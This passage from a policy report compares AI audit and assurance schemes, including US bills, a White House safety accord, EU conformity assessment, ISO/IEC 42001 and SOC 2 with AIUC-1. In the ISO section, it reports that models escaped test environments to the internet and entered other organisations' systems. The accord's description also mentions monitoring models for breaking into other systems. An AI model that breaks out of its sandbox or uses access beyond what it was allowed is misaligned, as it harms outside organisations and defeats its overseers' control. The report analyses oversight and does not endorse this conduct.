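In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed verification organisation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would license and oversee these organisations. Cybersecurity Dive also describes a federal licence, but IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the organisations "state-licensed".

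The auditors would do more than their counterparts in Illinois. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says they would review both whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether its safeguards are adequate. Reviewing adequacy prevents a company from passing simply by following a vague framework, since an auditor could object that a promise of "appropriate testing" protects nobody. But it also gives the auditor far more discretion, because "adequate" has the same weakness as "appropriate" in ForHumanity's catalogue.

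IAPP adds that audits would take place twice a year and that the draft would protect the auditors from liability. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. An audit at that level takes months, so an auditor might have to begin the next one as soon as she had finished the last. The protection from liability would make it easier to recruit auditors who fear lawsuits, but would weaken one of their reasons to be careful.

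The draft would also restrict state laws for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. If Congress passed it in 2027 and the restriction covered the Illinois audits, it could displace the first two or three rounds. The engrossed Illinois text would let a developer comply with a federal law instead, if the state recognised that law as requiring equivalent or stricter audits.

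In July, the same two representatives introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it too would require independent audits and transparency reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "AI-related development expenditures" to include spending on training and evaluating models. A size test based on spending could cover the well-funded start-up that Illinois's test would miss.

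Some supporters want to go further. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for compulsory vetting before release, by either CAISI or private verification organisations. A vetting body has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, which is harder than judging whether the company kept its promises. A mistake would either delay a useful product or allow the release of a dangerous one. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes compulsory audits, with criminal penalties for material non-compliance.

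### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems,
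- an internal team that checks whether those controls work,
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing,
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The arrangement closely resembles a listed company's system of controls, internal auditors, external auditor and audit committee. But a listed company's auditor can also rely on accounting rules, auditing standards and a regulator. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

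Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favoured firms like it, but the objection is correct. The Illinois law, unlike the accord, at least bars financial ties and requires some expertise in model safety.

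#### Auditors before criteria

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists the dates they agreed:

| What each company should do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
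| Publish a timetable for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to apply. That order is defensible, since an audit starts with weeks of scoping and planning. But a company with a deadline at the end of January may ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and she would then be judging her own work. The contract could avoid this by forbidding her to draft the standards and requiring her to publish an opinion on whether they are suitable before she tests anything.

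The standards will also be internal to each company. Under the IAASB's ISAE 3000, criteria that a company writes for itself are not presumed to be suitable. The six companies agreed in September to meet regularly to develop common standards, but until those standards exist, auditors at Meta and Google may check different things.

The wording of the December statement is also a problem. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". In September, the auditor's job was to assess whether the company's controls worked. Monitoring is one of those controls, so an auditor who did it would become part of the system she was supposed to examine.

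The December commitments vary in quality as pass-fail criteria. An outsider could mark "hire an external auditor" as met by looking at a signed contract, however narrow the contract was. But a company that aimed to hold a board meeting would have kept its promise even if it never held one. Stan notes that the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A deadline for publishing the auditor's opinion would help outsiders more than all five existing deadlines.

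### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI the way product law regulates lifts and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which the amended Act defines as demonstrating whether the system fulfils the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission, these requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other things. A provider that substantially modifies the system must repeat the assessment.

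#### Who does the assessment

Under the Act, most providers of high-risk systems may check their own systems and sign a declaration. This applies to seven of the eight high-risk areas the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit. No outsider examines the system first, so this isn't an audit as accountants or Lam and colleagues would define it. A hiring tool that needs an independent bias audit in New York can be sold in Paris after only its maker has checked it.

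The eighth area is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces, where the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. AI in an already regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

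A notified body can refuse a certificate, and without one the provider may not sell the system. None of the American laws sets so clear a consequence. A provider that assesses its own system and finds a failure fixes the system or doesn't launch it, so the public sees only declarations that systems passed. National authorities can later inspect the system, order its withdrawal and impose fines.

Classification depends largely on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider specifies. This resembles New York's loophole but is harder to exploit. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the European definition covers sales material as well as instructions and technical documents. A company that advertised a chatbot for screening job applicants couldn't change its classification by calling it a general assistant in the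 manual.

The Act also requires a new assessment when an update is a substantial modification. A change counts as substantial if the provider hadn't planned for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore describe its expected updates in advance and have them assessed together. Auditors outside Europe could use the same rule to decide when a certificate lapses.

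General-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, don't go through conformity assessment. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't require an independent audit of the result.

#### The missing standards

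The EU AI Act's requirements for "appropriate" accuracy and human oversight are too vague for an assessor to check. The Act therefore relies on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows them gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities start by assuming that its system complies.

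The European Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards in May 2023. They missed the August 2025 deadline, and in spring 2026 the Commission still described the work as unfinished. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, dealt with quality management, so an assessor would learn more from it about a company's procedures than about how often its system may fail.

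The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission argued that companies couldn't reasonably comply without standards, and proposed postponing the rules to December 2027 at the latest for the eight listed areas and August 2028 for regulated products. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 then postponed them. It also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. Providers of those products won't know all their criteria until it does.

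The European delay shows the risk of legislating before writing the criteria. Three years after the request, the authorities had a law, penalties and a procedure for approving assessors, but no agreed requirements for the assessors to check. A provider of biometric systems that has no standards to follow must go to a notified body, which has no standards to apply either and must interpret the Act's general wording by itself.

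Cooley reports that Vietnam has taken a similar approach to high-risk AI, with conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before a system goes into use and after significant changes.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certifiers

A company can apply for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, without waiting for any of these laws. The standard covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The company has to assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, set objectives, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It must also decide which of the standard's 38 controls apply to it and justify leaving out the rest.

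The certificate doesn't cover how a model behaves. The chatbot company could earn it while its chatbot missed 5 per cent of users in crisis, if the company had identified the risk, measured the failures and made a plan to reduce them. ISO/IEC 42001 would support criteria such as C1, which requires the company to appoint a Crisis Safety Lead with authority to stop a release, but it has nothing like C2, which requires 299 test conversations without a failure.

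Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In 2026 it disclosed four cases in which its models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, as Mascellino notes. A company with a sound management system can still have accidents, so these cases don't necessarily mean the certifier made a mistake. But a customer would have been wrong to take the certificate as a promise about the models, because it covers only the management system.

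The certifier first reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A serious failure, called a major nonconformity, prevents certification until the company corrects it, while a minor one usually requires only an acceptable plan to fix it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly visits. It applies only to its stated scope, which may be one product or one office, so a buyer should read the scope first.

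ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to a general standard for management system certifiers, which requires them to be impartial and bars them from advising the clients they certify. The new standard requires auditors to understand AI and its risks, and includes rules for calculating how much time an audit needs. Without a minimum time, a certifier can win business by charging less for an audit that takes only two days. National accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide which certifiers to recognise.

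ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, so a certificate gives no presumption of conformity there.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

American software buyers are more used to a SOC 2 report, for which an accountant checks a company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, over availability, processing, confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The accountant's opinion takes one of the same four forms as in a financial audit.

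SOC 2 wasn't designed for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. An accountant doing a SOC 2 audit might confirm that only authorised staff can change a customer-service agent, without learning whether a customer can get it to refund an order twice. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is meant to fill this gap. It was developed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works on insuring agents. The standard covers areas including security, safety and reliability, and certification includes technical tests of the agent.

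The AICPA and AIUC have announced a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 with technical testing. Desai calls it promising and describes it as combining established assurance methods with technical testing, repeated every quarter as risks change. The combination addresses the common complaints that SOC 2 alone provides little information about an agent's behaviour and that testing alone provides little about the company, which can change the agent the next day.

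Quarterly retesting is a large improvement on a yearly audit, but may still be slow. A company that updates its agent every week releases about 13 versions a quarter, and a retest examines one of them. The SOC 2 part can help by checking whether the company tests the other twelve itself. AIUC-1 and SOC 2 also produce separate results, so an agent could hold a valid AIUC-1 certificate even if the accountant gave a qualified opinion on the company's controls. A badge on a website would probably show only the better result.

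AIUC has mixed incentives. It writes a standard and also earns money from insurance for certified agents, so it gains when more agents are certified. But if it bears part of the losses when those agents fail, lax tests will cost it money, and it will have more at stake than most auditors do.

### The uptake of ForHumanity's schemes

ForHumanity has worked on criteria for the AI Act since April 2021, a week after the Commission proposed the law. Its page *EU AI Act* lists two certification schemes, one for providers and one for organisations that use AI systems, and reports more than 2,600 contributors. ForHumanity intends the schemes for independent auditors and notified bodies.

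There is much less evidence that the schemes are used than that they have been drafted. ForHumanity names no regulator that has approved either scheme for the AI Act and no company that has passed an audit under one. Some clients may have kept their audits private, but a scheme meant to provide public assurance should have public certificates. None are on display after five years of work on this law, which suggests that uptake is low.

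ForHumanity's plan depends on official approval, but in the EU that role belongs to harmonised standards. A private catalogue, however precise, can't give a provider the same presumption of conformity. A notified body might still use ForHumanity's criteria as a working checklist, particularly while the official standards are missing. The delay to the high-risk rules has also postponed providers' need for such a checklist, so the low uptake is weak evidence about the quality of the criteria.

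### Procurement and insurance

#### Buyers

A large customer can create demand for audits without any law by refusing to buy from a supplier that hasn't had one. American law doesn't generally require software companies to have a SOC 2 report, for example, but many get one because business customers ask for it before they hand over data. Governments can do the same. Britain has required Cyber Essentials, a basic computer security certificate, for some of its contracts since 2014.

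So far there are only hints that customers require AI audits from their suppliers. New York's law puts no duty on the vendors of hiring tools, but some published bias audits anyway, presumably because their customers needed them. The joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering suggests that accountants expect customers to ask about agents. Neither example shows how many contracts require an AI audit or how many suppliers have lost a sale because they didn't have one.

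Buyers also tend to ask for what is easy to specify, such as "ISO/IEC 42001 or equivalent". The certificates they receive cover how a vendor manages AI, but buyers need to know about the model itself. A hospital would learn more from a contract that named the model version, the test population and the highest acceptable failure rate, and gave an auditor of the hospital's choice access to repeat the test. Usually only large buyers can negotiate such terms, so a school that wants one chatbot licence will have to accept what the vendor offers.

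#### Insurers

An insurer could require an audit before it covers an AI system, or charge less after a good result. To set the discount, it needs to know how much less it would pay in claims on certified systems, and it can't calculate that from a handful of claims against systems that have since changed.

Many insurers have instead excluded the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can add to business liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that excludes this harm has no reason to want an audit, since it won't pay either way. Its customers may then look for cover from a specialist insurer such as AIUC, which can demand certification. Insurance could plausibly lead to many audits and make AI systems safer, but public evidence that it has done either is still lacking.

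### Should the law require audits?

The best reason to make audits compulsory is that a company that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary one or keep the report private. A compulsory audit with a published opinion removes both options. The accord, by contrast, places even a moral obligation on only the six companies that signed it. Compulsory audits also assure audit firms of future work, which may persuade them to train people, and Illinois has given them until 2028 to do so.

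A third party can also notice what insiders overlook. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But a legal duty to have an audit doesn't remove two difficulties the Center warns about: it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and people don't agree on the main risks.

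#### Small firms

Cost is a much stronger objection to audits for small firms than for large ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.12 per cent of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, but 15 to 30 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $2 million. Desai worries that expensive assurance would shut out smaller developers and wants requirements to match the risk.

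A size threshold mostly solves this, but it leaves small companies with dangerous products unaudited. A narrower audit would help these companies more than an exemption. The crisis-help audit of the chatbot company covers one product and has five criteria, so it takes far less work than an examination of a frontier developer. Small firms can still end up paying for audits if a large customer that has to pass an audit demands one from each of its suppliers.

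#### Criteria fixed too early

Lawmakers who write a test into a statute may be stuck with it after it stops working. If a 2024 law had set a pass mark on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, auditors would have had to keep using it even after OpenAI recommended abandoning it in February 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend California's approach of making developers disclose their practices first, so that later rules can draw on the evidence, but they also want the state to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment.

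The objection is strong against fixed tests but much weaker against a duty to be audited. A legislature can require audits and their publication while letting a standing body revise the criteria every year. Illinois kept the criteria flexible by letting each developer write most of its own. If California's working groups produce good standards, Illinois could require auditors to use them, which would keep the criteria flexible without leaving developers to write them.

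#### Too few auditors, and too little candour

Requiring audits before there are enough competent auditors will produce hurried reports, and Gujarat's compulsory audits produced false reports. The Illinois law has rules on conflicts of interest but provides for no body to recheck a sample of the auditors' work, a job that engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Lawyers also worry that companies will have a reason to keep frank discussions of risk out of files an auditor might read if prosecutors and plaintiffs can use the audit report. Cooley advises developers to review how their audits involve legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Some caution is reasonable, but a company that routed every safety test through its lawyers could leave the auditor with little to inspect. The law could bar companies from using privilege to withhold test results and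 incident records from the auditor, and in return limit how far others may use the auditor's working papers in court.

These objections are reasons to start with the largest developers and recheck their auditors' work. They don't justify relying on promises like those made in December, which set a date for hiring an auditor but no date for the auditor to report.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Criteria | Who does the work | Possible findings | After a failure |
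|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, from 2028 | A large developer's compliance and controls | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework | Independent auditor whom the developer picks and pays | Substantially complied or not, with deviations | Published report; possible fines if the attorney general sues |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A large developer's compliance and safeguards | Its own framework, plus adequacy of safeguards | Organisation with a federal licence | Whether it complies and whether safeguards are adequate | Nothing yet, because it isn't law |
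| White House accord | A signatory's safety controls | Internal standards, due 31 January 2027 | External auditor or evaluator, with no set qualification | Undefined | Board committee should see to repairs; no legal penalty |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | A high-risk system | The Act's requirements; harmonised standards unfinished | The provider itself | Declaration of conformity, or none | Provider may not sell; authorities can order withdrawal or impose fines |
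| EU AI Act, outside assessment | Some biometric systems and regulated products | The same, plus product law where it applies | Notified body | Certificate or refusal | Provider may not sell |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system | The standard and the controls the company selects | Certifier, ideally accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 | Conformity, or minor or major nonconformities | No certificate, or suspension |
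| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A company's controls and its AI agents | AICPA criteria and AIUC-1 | Accountant and technical testers | One of four opinions, and a certificate or none | Possible loss of customers or insurance |
| ForHumanity's AI Act schemes | An AI system and the organisation behind it | Binary criteria drawn from the Act | Auditor with a ForHumanity licence | Certificate or letter of non-compliance | No certificate; no separate legal penalty |
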